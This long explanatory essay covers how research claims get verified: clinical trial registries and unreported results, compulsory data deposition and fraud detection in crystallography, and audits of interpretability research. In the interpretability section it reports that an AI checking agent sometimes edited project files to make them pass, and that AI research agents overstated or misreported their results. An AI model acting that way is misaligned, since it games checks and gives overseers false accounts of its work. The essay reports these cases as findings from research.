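The *Annals* editors made a better argument when they complained that registry entries are often vague, outdated or wrong. Goldacre and colleagues had themselves found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. They replied that contradictory plans are a problem with the trial, and that the paper should tell readers about them.

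A single missing secondary outcome was enough for a letter, and COMPare did not measure how often the discrepancies made a treatment look better, so the figure of 87 per cent does not mean that 87 per cent of the papers were misleading. For 13 of the 67 trials (19 per cent), the paper left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is a more serious fault. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which a median of 31 per cent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies checked whether the changes favoured significant results and found that they did in about half the trials.

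Without a registry, readers could not have found any of this. The journals had the registry entries and the authority to ask for corrections before publication, but in most cases they had not used them.

### Missing results and unused fines

By 2018 the first trials under the detailed US regulations had reached their deadline for posting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, tracked them until September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (40.9 per cent) of the 4,209 trials that were due, and late for another 964. The other 1,523, more than a third, had no results. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

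Companies had about three times the odds of reporting results on time that universities and hospitals had, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. This may be because a large company has staff who handle such paperwork, while a doctor who runs one trial may never have posted results before. DeVito and colleagues blamed weak enforcement for the poor overall record.

A court ruling in February 2020 extended the duty to report results to many older trials, from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. In April 2026, the FDA reported that an internal analysis had found no submitted results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that were very likely to be covered and past their deadline. This looks slightly better than the 36 per cent in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable. The law firm King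 & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not disclose which period it examined. The new figure also counts late results as submitted. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took, on average, longer than the one-year limit to appear.

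The FDA can punish a sponsor only after several steps. It first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to check its records. The drug company Duchesnay received one about a trial of a treatment for nausea in pregnant adolescents. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and 30 days later it can begin to seek fines. These can reach $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. The government can also withhold grants.

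The FDA has almost never gone beyond the first step, a pre-notice. Columbia Gorge News reported in April 2026 that the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, but had imposed no fines. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page still listed no penalties in July. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that more than $5 billion in potential fines had gone uncollected.

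Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-founded group, petitioned the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency refused in February 2024 to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement, though it had begun to publish its pre-notices, as the group wanted.

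In March 2026 the FDA tried a gentler approach and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It followed up in October with noncompliance letters to two companies, including Duchesnay (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Europe has a similar problem. Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *Key Finding* that sponsors posted only 48 per cent of results within the legal time limit, and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures. In France, results were missing for 17 of the 25 trials that were due to report by November 2025, according to a letter from the campaign group Formindep (2026).

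Registration has at least made these gaps easier to count. In 2008 Turner's team had to go through the FDA's reviews drug by drug to find the missing antidepressant trials, whereas DeVito and colleagues could download the entire registry every month and list the overdue trials with their sponsors' names.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

Registries and journals are separate, so an editor can still reject a registered trial because its results are dull. A registered report removes this option. The authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Reviewers judge the plan and can suggest improvements while there is still time to make them. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever it finds. The authors then carry out the study and add the results.

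Registered reports deal with both problems from the start of the section. The journal guarantees publication even if the result is negative, so authors have less reason to abandon such a result or make it look better than it is. The journal also already has the original plan when the finished paper arrives, so it doesn't need an outside group to retrieve the plan from a registry. Turner and colleagues compare the arrangement to the FDA's, since the agency also sees the protocol first. They counted more than 300 journals that offered registered reports by November 2021, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt them.

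Some researchers worry that committing to a plan stifles exploration. The editors of *Annals* raised a similar concern in their reply to COMPare, writing that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They are right that plans are often imperfect. A team may discover halfway through a trial that a questionnaire does not work, or notice a benefit that nobody thought to list as an outcome.

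A team that registers a trial can still change its measures and report unplanned results, as long as it tells readers which results it planned and which it found along the way. Suppose a trial of a blood pressure drug finds no effect on strokes but a significant drop in migraines, one of 20 outcomes it measured. The team can publish the migraine result as exploratory, and readers will know that it could easily be due to chance. Another team can then register migraines as the primary outcome of a new trial. An AI developer could likewise explore freely before committing to an alarm threshold for a probe.

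The investigators in the registered heart trials still reported benefits beyond their primary outcomes, and readers could see that these were secondary findings. The COMPare team itself added two outcomes after its project began and labelled both as additions in its paper. One was a count of publicly available protocols, which some editors had said were more reliable than registry entries.

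## Deposited data and automatic checks in crystallography

Crystallographers' archives let readers check a published structure against the measurements behind it, much as a trial registry lets them check a paper against the study's plan. Computer programs do much of this checking. Automatic checks and outside researchers have found both honest mistakes and fabricated data in these archives, although some of the false structures stayed in the literature for years.

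### From a crystal to a model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it helps explain what the protein does. Crystallographers work it out in steps:

1. Grow a crystal, in which a vast number of copies of the molecule line up in a repeating pattern.
2. Fire X-rays at it. The crystal scatters them into thousands of separate beams, called reflections, and a detector records how bright each one is.
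3. Convert each brightness into an amplitude, which is the height of the wave. Each wave also has a phase, the position of its crests relative to those of the other waves, but the detector cannot record this.
4. Estimate the phases in some other way, for example by soaking heavy atoms into the crystal or by starting from a similar structure that is already known.
5. Combine the amplitudes and phases into an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the molecule's electrons are.
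6. Fit a chain of atoms into the map, then adjust it until it predicts the measured amplitudes as closely as possible. This adjustment is called refinement.

The published structure is the list of atomic positions from the last step. It is an interpretation of a map, and the map depends on estimated phases. The room for error grows as the resolution gets worse. Resolution is the size of the finest detail the data can show, measured in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). At 1.8 Å a program can often build much of the model by itself, but at 4.5 Å a coiled stretch of protein looks like a plain cylinder.

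Most people who use a crystal structure never see the electron density map. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (2014) warns that many users know little about how researchers determine structures, and may treat a model as the only possible interpretation of the data. Checking a model requires the measured amplitudes as well as the atomic positions.

### R and R-free

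The usual measure of how well a model fits its data is the R factor:

R = Σ | |Fobs| − |Fcalc| | / Σ |Fobs|

|Fobs| is the measured amplitude of a reflection, |Fcalc| is the amplitude the model predicts, and the sums run over all the reflections. A perfect fit gives an R of zero. Suppose a crystal gives only three reflections, with measured amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and the model predicts 90, 66 and 44. The absolute differences add up to 20 and the measured amplitudes to 200, so R is 0.10, or 10 per cent.

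*To B or not to B* (2012) explains that refinement minimises a quantity very close to R, so R normally falls as refinement goes on. R can fall even when the model is getting worse. If a crystallographer adds 50 water molecules that are not really there, the program can place each one where it cancels a little of the measurement error, and R will fall.

In 1992 Axel Brünger proposed setting some reflections aside before refinement starts. R-free is R calculated from these reflections alone. The 50 false water molecules cancel errors in the reflections the program fitted, but the held-out reflections have different errors, so R-free stays the same or rises. According to *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons* (2019), researchers typically hold out about 2,000 reflections. If R-free rises while the ordinary R falls, the researchers may have given the model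 too much freedom or refined it badly.

### How deposition became compulsory

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) opened in 1971 with seven structures, when scientists shared coordinates by mailing each other boxes of punched cards. Deposition was voluntary, but in the 1980s some crystallographers began to argue that journals should require it, and almost 200 signed a petition (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020, *The data universe of structural biology*).

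The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) spent several years working out a rule on depositing data. Some researchers worried that their early results would be inaccurate in detail, and wanted time to finish analysing their data. The IUCr's *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989) was a compromise. Authors should deposit both coordinates and diffraction data when they published, but they could ask the archive to keep the coordinates private for up to a year and the diffraction data for up to four. The only enforcement provision was a statement in each paper that the authors had made the deposit. Berman and colleagues say that the diffraction data were optional in practice.

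Journals did not always apply even this rule. In *Making protein structure coordinates available*, a letter written while the 1989 policy was in force, Wlodawer reports finding papers without coordinates in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry*. He wrote to all four journals. *Cell* and *Nature* did not answer, but the other two did, and the coordinates were deposited. He also asked why the archive was holding back 19 sets of coordinates for lysozyme, one of the first proteins to have its structure solved. Authors who wanted a delay usually said they needed time to interpret their results or had commercial secrets to protect. Wlodawer thought that better methods had largely removed the first reason, and that publicly funded researchers should not use the second. Others feared that companies would stop publishing structures or would publish them in journals with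 no deposition rule.

In 2000 the IUCr ended the delay for coordinates, cut the delay for diffraction data to six months and required authors publishing in its own journals to deposit both. On 1 February 2008 the PDB stopped accepting crystal structures without their diffraction data, a change announced in the *2007 News* of the wwPDB, the international consortium that runs the archive. Most journals already required a PDB code, so an author who withheld the data could no longer get the code needed to publish in them.

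By then most crystallographers were already complying. In the first half of 2007, 93.7 per cent of new crystal structures came with diffraction data, according to *Depositing NMR Structures with ADIT-NMR*, a newsletter from the RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch. Data were missing more often for older entries. The RCSB PDB's *Newsletter* (2008) reported 40,855 X-ray structures but only 30,057 files of diffraction data as of 1 January 2008, so outsiders could not check roughly a quarter of the structures against the measurements.

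The Protein Data Bank now holds more than 230,000 structures. Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, estimate that preserving the data costs about 1 per cent as much as determining the structures.

### A file format that programs can check

Chemists use the same method on much smaller molecules. In the late 1960s, a routine structure took several months. By 2009, one detector could collect 1,000 data sets a year (Spek, 2009, *Structure validation in chemical crystallography*). Referees could not recalculate that many structures by hand.

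The Crystallographic Information File (CIF) made it possible to automate much of this work. It is a text file in which every value follows a standard label. For example, the label "_cell_length_a" always introduces the length of one edge of the unit cell, the box of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal. A program can find this number in any CIF and recalculate whatever depends on it. *The Role of Journals in Maintaining Data Integrity* (McMahon, 1996) describes how the format helped the IUCr's journal *Acta Crystallographica* check the numbers in its papers.

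The journal's checking program, checkCIF, looks for missing values, contradictions and implausible chemistry, and lists alerts graded by seriousness, with A the most serious. Spek describes a structure whose electric charges did not balance, an error that the authors and referees had missed. But an accurate structure can still be misdescribed. In another of his examples, researchers published borax, a common mineral, as a new compound, and the mistake went unnoticed until a reader spotted it.

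An alert is a reason to look more closely. Sometimes the unusual feature is real, or the crystal was poor. Referees do not always treat alerts that way. In *Responding to CheckCIF "Experts"*, Slebodnick, Edwards and colleagues (2025) quote a referee who wanted them to reprocess their data until no A or B alerts remained.

Protein crystallographers took much longer to accept a common format. The PDB's original file format had 80 columns and could not hold the largest structures. A version of CIF for large molecules appeared in the 1990s, but hundreds of programs used the old format and people could read it easily. Berman and colleagues describe the resistance to switching as very strong. Software developers agreed to switch only in 2011, and the PDB made the new format compulsory for X-ray structures in 2019.

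### Percentile scores for proteins

In its early years the PDB checked that files were in the right format and that the geometry of the molecule was sensible, but it did not compare the model with the diffraction data. Once the data were compulsory, it could. A task force met in April 2008 to choose the tests, and Read, Adams and colleagues (2011), in *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank*, set out its recommendations. The archive would give each author a short validation report to pass on to editors and referees. The report covers, among other things:

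- R-free;
- the clashscore, which is the number of pairs of atoms per 1,000 atoms that overlap by at least 0.4 Å;
- the share of amino acids where the protein's backbone twists at an angle that good structures almost never contain;
- the share of amino acids that fit their part of the electron density map unusually badly.

Sliders show how the main scores compare with those of other structures. A clashscore at the 90th percentile is better than the clashscores of 90 per cent of structures in the archive. A second percentile compares the structure only with others of similar resolution, since nobody can place atoms as accurately with 3.5 Å data as with 1.5 Å data. An old structure's percentile can drop as newer, better structures are added to the archive.

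Programs can do this checking because crystallographers know a lot about what a plausible structure looks like. Some of that knowledge comes from physics. Two atoms cannot occupy the same space, the molecules in a crystal must touch or it would fall apart, and real measurements contain noise. The rest comes from earlier structures. Read and colleagues plotted the backbone angles of 582,000 amino acids from 4,400 good protein structures. More than half of the plot was empty, and only one amino acid in 2,000 fell outside the outer boundary they drew. In the early 1990s, when the PDB held about 1,000 structures, researchers drew less accurate boundaries that excluded some possible angles. Decades of deposited structures have therefore improved the checks. Interpretability researchers have no comparable collection of verified circuits.

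The reliability of a check depends on its reference values. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) reports an automatic test of the chemical bonds in 840 structures of the rock salt type, one of the simplest structure types. Only 50.8 per cent passed, partly because of faults in the test's parameters.

Tests also differ in how much a good score means. Refinement programs pull bond lengths towards standard values, so normal bond lengths may show only that the program worked. The programs rarely do this to backbone angles, so these are a more independent test, like held-out reflections. A good overall score doesn't guarantee that the few atoms around a drug's binding site are right, so the report also lists individual problems.

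Referees can use the report only if it reaches them in time for their review. *Acta Crystallographica Section D* began to require it in 2010, and the wwPDB asked other journals to do the same, according to Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2013). They were replying to criticism in *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (2013), which found that some authors deposited their structures only after a journal had accepted the paper. Many journals now ask for the report with the manuscript.

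### A sign error that lasted five years

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five incorrect papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial transporter proteins. Biologists were interested in such proteins because of their role in drug resistance.

Every reflection has a partner on the opposite side of the diffraction pattern. Heavy atoms in the crystal make one partner slightly brighter than the other, and crystallographers use the difference to tell the correct map from its mirror image. A program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the partners, so the team got the mirror image. Protein helices normally coil to the right, but in this map they coiled to the left. The team built right-handed helices into it anyway and connected some of them in the wrong order, which left almost every atom in the wrong place.

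Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, tested how easily this could happen by deliberately swapping the partners in data from two other proteins. The standard statistics for judging phases were almost identical with and without the error. The left-handed helices would have been hard to miss in a detailed map, but at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA study, Jeffrey found it very difficult to tell which way they coiled.

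The first model of MsbA had a high R-free, which was a warning sign. Structures at this resolution had an average R-free of 33 per cent, with a range from 22 to 45, and the model was near the top. Chang's team attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and refined 16 copies of the model at once, so that the atoms could spread out. R-free fell by 7 percentage points, but the gap between R and R-free widened from 7 to 11 points, which is a sign of overfitting.

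Two other choices made the numbers look better. The crystals contained several nearly identical copies of the protein, which made some reflections closely related to one another. The team picked held-out reflections at random, so many of them were closely related to fitted ones and were not an independent test. It also discarded the weakest reflections. When Jeffrey looked at the corrected structures, he found that this could lower R by up to 4 percentage points. He suspects that the team concentrated on getting R-free into the "publishable range" when it should have looked harder at how the model fitted the map. A probe's held-out score can be similarly inflated if its test prompts closely resemble its training prompts.

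The PDB files did little to expose the error. Some gave the position of only one atom per amino acid, too little for most checks. The source code of the faulty program was also unavailable. Christopher Higgins, who also worked on transporters, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why" (*Retractions unsettle structural bio*).

The proof came in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a clearer structure of a related transporter that did not match the earlier structures. That December, Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew three papers from *Science* in *Retraction* (2006), more than five years after the first one appeared. Retractions of the other two papers followed. Other papers had cited the five a total of 729 times. The biochemist Gregory Petsko, quoted in Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), said that some scientists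 had been unable to publish results that contradicted the structures, and that at least one had a grant application rejected.

Read and colleagues say that the checks they recommend would have flagged this kind of error, because a model built into a mirror-image map scores extremely badly on most of them. Scoring a model this way requires a full set of atoms, which low-resolution data cannot always support. For one of the corrected EmrE structures, the team again deposited one atom per amino acid because it could not place the other atoms with confidence, according to *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (2009).

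### Invented measurements

R-free compares a model with data, so it cannot show whether the data are real. If someone calculates the amplitudes from a model, the held-out amplitudes will agree with that model as well as the rest do.

In December 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham said it planned to retract 12 PDB entries and 10 papers by its former crystallographer H. M. Krishna Murthy. The best known was the structure of C3b, an immune protein, which *Nature* had published in 2006. The structure contradicted other models of the protein, and in August 2007 a rival group published its objections there.

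Much of the university's evidence came from the deposited files. CMBI, a bioinformatics centre in the Netherlands, reproduces that evidence with its own comments. In the C3b entry, the molecules did not form a connected crystal. Thirty pairs of atoms were impossibly close together, yet the electron density map showed all of them clearly. In a map from real data, misplaced atoms usually sit where there is little density, so this map probably came from the model. The data also showed no effect from the disordered water that fills the gaps in a protein crystal.

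Other entries contained copied numbers. Crystallographers give each atom a B factor, which describes how much its position varies. In one entry, every B factor was 16.00 lower than in the earlier structure Murthy had started from, so he could not have refined them as his paper said. He replaced another entry after critics pointed out clashes between its atoms. The new version had 155 fewer water molecules but the same R and R-free to three decimal places, which is not possible if both sets of values were really calculated. The university found no raw data for any of the 12 entries.

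The software to catch these problems already existed. CMBI ran the entries through the 1999 version of its checking program, WHAT_CHECK, and found long lists of clashes and distorted angles. It concluded that referees would have had a fair chance of spotting the problems if they had seen the program's report.

Removing the entries took more than eight years. The dates in the table come from the wwPDB's *Statement on Retraction of PDB Entries and 2018 ORI Finding*.

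| Date | Entries removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 1 | Journal retracted the paper |
| February 2010 | 3 | Journals retracted the papers |
| January 2016 (C3b) | 1 | *Nature* retracted the paper |
| May 2018 | 7 | Federal finding of misconduct |

The archive removes a structure only after the journal retracts the paper or a government agency publishes a formal finding, so an employer's request is not enough. The US Office of Research Integrity issued its finding in April 2018, and the archive removed the last seven entries the next month. One of them had been there since October 2000. Grant reports in *Fraudulent Paper Pulled* that neither *Nature* nor the authors fully explained why the C3b retraction came six years after the university's announcement. Two of the six authors, including Murthy, had not agreed to the retraction.

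Such cases continued after depositing diffraction data became compulsory. In *Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model*, Rupp (2012) examined the structure of a birch pollen protein from a 2010 paper. Its R of 27 per cent and R-free of 30 per cent looked ordinary for 2.8 Å data, but a public database that automatically re-refines PDB entries had reduced them to 13 and 18 per cent, which is far too low for that resolution. Rupp continued the refinement and reached an R of 1.9 per cent. The amplitudes also had almost no noise, and he concluded that someone had calculated them from a model. The original R values had looked ordinary because the published model differed from the one that matched the data.

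Rupp wanted crystallographers to keep the original detector images, which are much harder to invent than a table of amplitudes. The PDB encourages authors to deposit these images elsewhere but does not require it.

### One set of data, 18 compounds

In December 2009 the editors of *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, which publishes small-molecule structures, announced that at least 70 structures, most of them published in 2007, were fakes. The first 70 came from two groups at Jinggangshan University in China. Harrison, Simpson and Weil (2009) explain in *Editorial* that the groups took genuine data from a compound someone else had already described, changed one or more atoms in the model, such as copper to zinc or nickel, and reported a new compound. They usually altered the unit cell dimensions by less than 4 per cent and deleted some reflections to make the copying harder to detect. They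 used one set of data for 18 supposedly different structures.

Ton Spek found the fraud by accident while testing new versions of the checking programs on back issues. One test checks whether two bonded atoms vibrate by about the same amount along the line between them, as they should. If a model has zinc where the crystal had copper, it has too many electrons at that point, and the refinement program compensates by making the atom appear to vibrate more. Spek noticed unexplained alerts of this kind and odd distances between metals and their neighbours. A colleague's program then compared the deposited data files in pairs and showed that supposedly separate experiments had used the same measurements.

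The checks in use when the papers came out examined one structure at a time, so they could not detect that two papers shared their data. The fake structures fitted the data slightly worse than the genuine ones, but not by enough to cause concern. Harrison and colleagues were more disappointed that chemically impossible structures had got past the referees. Some editors had rejected suspicious submissions, but each took them for isolated mistakes.

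Authors can often explain away a single alert. *Validation of experimental molecular crystal structures with dispersion-corrected density functional theory calculations* (2010) checked 20 of the fakes differently, by calculating whether the atoms would stay in their published positions. The atoms moved far enough to show that the structures were wrong as published. However, their authors could have replied that they had only misplaced some hydrogen atoms, which are hard to locate with X-rays. Identical data files are much harder to explain away. Harrison and colleagues say they could not easily have discovered the fraud without the deposited data, and they urged other journals to require authors to deposit theirs.

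The authors signed forms agreeing to retract all 70 papers, about two years after most of them appeared. Correction has been slower where the fakes are spread over many journals. In 2022 the researcher David Bimler identified about 800 papers, mainly in crystallography and chemistry journals, as the work of a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of made-up research. *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures* (Singh Chawla, 2023) reports that the Cambridge Structural Database, the main archive for small molecules, flagged 992 structures from these papers and had retracted 209 of them by April 2023. Many of the others remain, with a warning, because the predatory journals that published them often won't bother to withdraw a paper, even when they know it is fake.

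## What interpretability papers report and how well they hold up

Researchers have now audited interpretability research much as Ioannidis and colleagues audited microarray papers. In 2026, one team checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and another reran the code behind 30 pieces of research. Other researchers have tested whether the field's methods find patterns in networks that have learned nothing, and whether separate teams reach the same explanation of the same network.

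### Assumptions behind causal claims

A claim that a circuit or feature causes a behaviour depends on identification assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for these assumptions in ten papers from 2023 and 2024. The papers covered circuits, SAEs, probes and causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a validation score as if it settled the causal question, and another three partly did so. Such a score might measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves, but a circuit can preserve a behaviour without being the mechanism the model normally uses.

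One of the ten, by Wang and colleagues, describes a circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The team found the circuit by activation patching, but did not state the assumption that patching leaves dormant parallel pathways switched off. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed how patching can mislead. When they patched what looked like the right direction in a model's activations, the output changed as expected, but patching a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the change in output could not show which direction the model relied on.

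Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence of how common these omissions are. In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, and the table shows how often they agreed.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
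| Does it test whether its claim could be false? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it use a validation score in place of assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

The coders agreed on disclosure for 57 per cent of papers, which is a weak result because they would have agreed on about 42 per cent by chance. They disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear about their assumptions, but the coding rules may have been unclear too. Another coder's disclosure labels for the 30 papers matched the earlier ones little better than chance (a kappa of 0.08). The team counted 19 or 26 papers that used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how it settled disagreements.

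The coders of the 30 papers saw only each paper's title, abstract and metadata, such as the year and venue. Lin and Liu describe the absence of assumptions sections in all 30 as their most robust finding, but an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper contains. The evidence about full texts comes from the first ten papers, which one person coded. The 30-paper audit can show only how researchers present their claims in abstracts. Between 18 and 22 of the 30 abstracts implied a causal claim without stating it explicitly.

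### Rerunning the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested whether interpretability research holds up when someone runs the code. They built an AI agent, MechEvalAgent, that reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist. The checklist covers coherence (such as whether the conclusions match the results), reproducibility, and whether the findings extend to new models or data.

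Only ten of the 30 projects were by people, and those ten were all published research with public code. AI agents produced the other 20. In ten of these the agents tried to replicate known results, and in the other ten they explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

Over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure. At least 28 of the 30 projects therefore failed on reproducibility, including at least eight of the ten written by humans. A project could fail on reproducibility without having wrong results, because one failed item was enough and some items were minor. For example, a project could fail because its code was needlessly repetitive, or because a block of code produced an error, although the AI agents often fixed such errors in a later block. The team also ran MechEvalAgent three times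 and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

Some of the failures were serious:

- A human-written project on removing concepts from a model had no code for two of the paper's experiments, a probe analysis and a test of resistance to attacks.
- An AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not said so.
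- Another AI agent concluded that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit achieved −4.2 per cent of the full model's performance.

Three of the researchers also went through the checklist by hand, one person per project. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. Some of the 51 reflect different readings of the checklist, since MechEvalAgent marked copied blocks of code as redundant where the human reviewers did not. The reviewers rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped develop it. The 20 failures it missed included a figure that an AI agent had presented as an average over several tasks but had taken from only one.

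MechEvalAgent, which could run the code, agreed with the human reviewers more than 80 per cent of the time, while versions that could only read the materials agreed about 45 per cent of the time. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes on a project by an AI agent and about an hour on a human-written one, while the reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project. Such a tool could make active checking practical for journals, but it needs supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

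Replication is becoming easier in other ways. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey. They still describe reproducibility as underreported, and say papers often show carefully selected examples and leave out failures.

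### Finding sentiment in a random network

Code can run correctly and still reproduce a meaningless result. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, a language model from 2018. They gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then trained a probe to tell positive from negative reviews, and it did better than chance.

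Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations tend to go with words like "wonderful" or "dreadful" although the network itself has learned nothing.

Méloux and colleagues propose a null baseline that works for any interpretability method:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or the share of a behaviour that a circuit preserves.
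2. Apply the method to the trained model and record the score.
3. Make B copies of the model with new random weights.
4. Repeat the whole method on each copy, including training a new probe, and record those scores.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained model, call this number k, and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The team used 20 random copies. If none of them matches the trained model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one copy matches it, p rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant. The version of BERT they used has 12 layers, and a Bonferroni correction for testing all 12 would lower the threshold to about 0.004. Meeting that threshold would require at least 239 random copies.

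With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT detected sentiment far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

The sentiment result means that the probe's accuracy alone was not evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. BERT may still have information about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and a test with only 20 copies can miss a modest difference.

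The choice of baseline also matters. Méloux and colleagues mention shuffling the labels as an alternative to randomising the weights, but this would not have exposed the problem in the random BERT. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new sentences, so the random network would have passed the test. In another experiment, they probed the small model Pythia-160M for the coordinates of places. The random copies kept the trained vectors for each input token, so the test measured what the later layers added, and the final layers passed it.

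Other methods also need random-network baselines. Méloux and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in random networks using SAEs, and Sutter and colleagues, who proved that causal abstraction methods can generally produce explanations for random networks. Even so, Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar".

### Several explanations for one behaviour

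An explanation can outperform every random network without being the only one that fits. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit containing just one pathway preserves the behaviour, so two teams could publish circuits with no components in common and both get perfect scores for sufficiency. Both circuits would fail a test of necessity, because the model can use one pathway when researchers disable the other. McGrath and colleagues observed this kind of compensation in 2023 and named it the "hydra effect".

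Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if the data cannot single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability by describing each research task in three parts: a set of questions about the model, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error. For an explanation e, they define

L(e) = the average, over all the questions, of the error between the model's real answer and the answer e predicts.

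The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest possible L. In the example, if researchers ask only what the model outputs when they disable everything outside the circuit, circuits A and B tie, with no error. If they also ask what happens when they disable A, the explanation that only A matters predicts a failure, but the model still gets the right answer. An explanation that lists A and B as alternatives answers both questions correctly.

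More varied experiments can therefore rule out some explanations, but they require more resources, and considering a broader class of explanations introduces new ones that fit the results equally well. Researchers can identify the effect of disabling a particular component by measuring it, but this measurement does not establish where the mechanism is located. A paper can report the effect accurately and still draw too strong a conclusion by claiming that the mechanism is located in that component.

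Méloux and colleagues infer that a network has no single correct explanation, and that which explanation is right depends on what people want to use it for. This conclusion may be too pessimistic for small networks, where researchers have sometimes reconciled explanations that seemed incompatible.

### Three papers on the same small network

In one such case, a network receives two permutations, or reorderings, of a few objects and must output the result of applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible input pairs, and researchers can test them all.

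In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks compose two permutations by representing each as a matrix, multiplying the matrices and choosing the answer that matches the product. They supported this with ablations, which disable parts of the network.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that individual neurons respond to sets of permutations called cosets, such as all the permutations that send object 1 to position 5. The 25 such combinations of object and position are together enough to identify any permutation. Most of the earlier evidence also fitted this account, but apart from one simple case, the team found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices.

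The team then altered the networks to test its theory. For example, swapping the components that encode the first and second permutations cut accuracy from 99.99 per cent to 1 per cent, as the team had expected.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same task and architecture and found that the two accounts partly agreed. Every network they examined had both the matrix-based and the coset-based patterns. The earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, the network has learned a small set of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves, and both patterns follow from this structure.

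Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not explain. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the original interventions were only weak evidence for that account.

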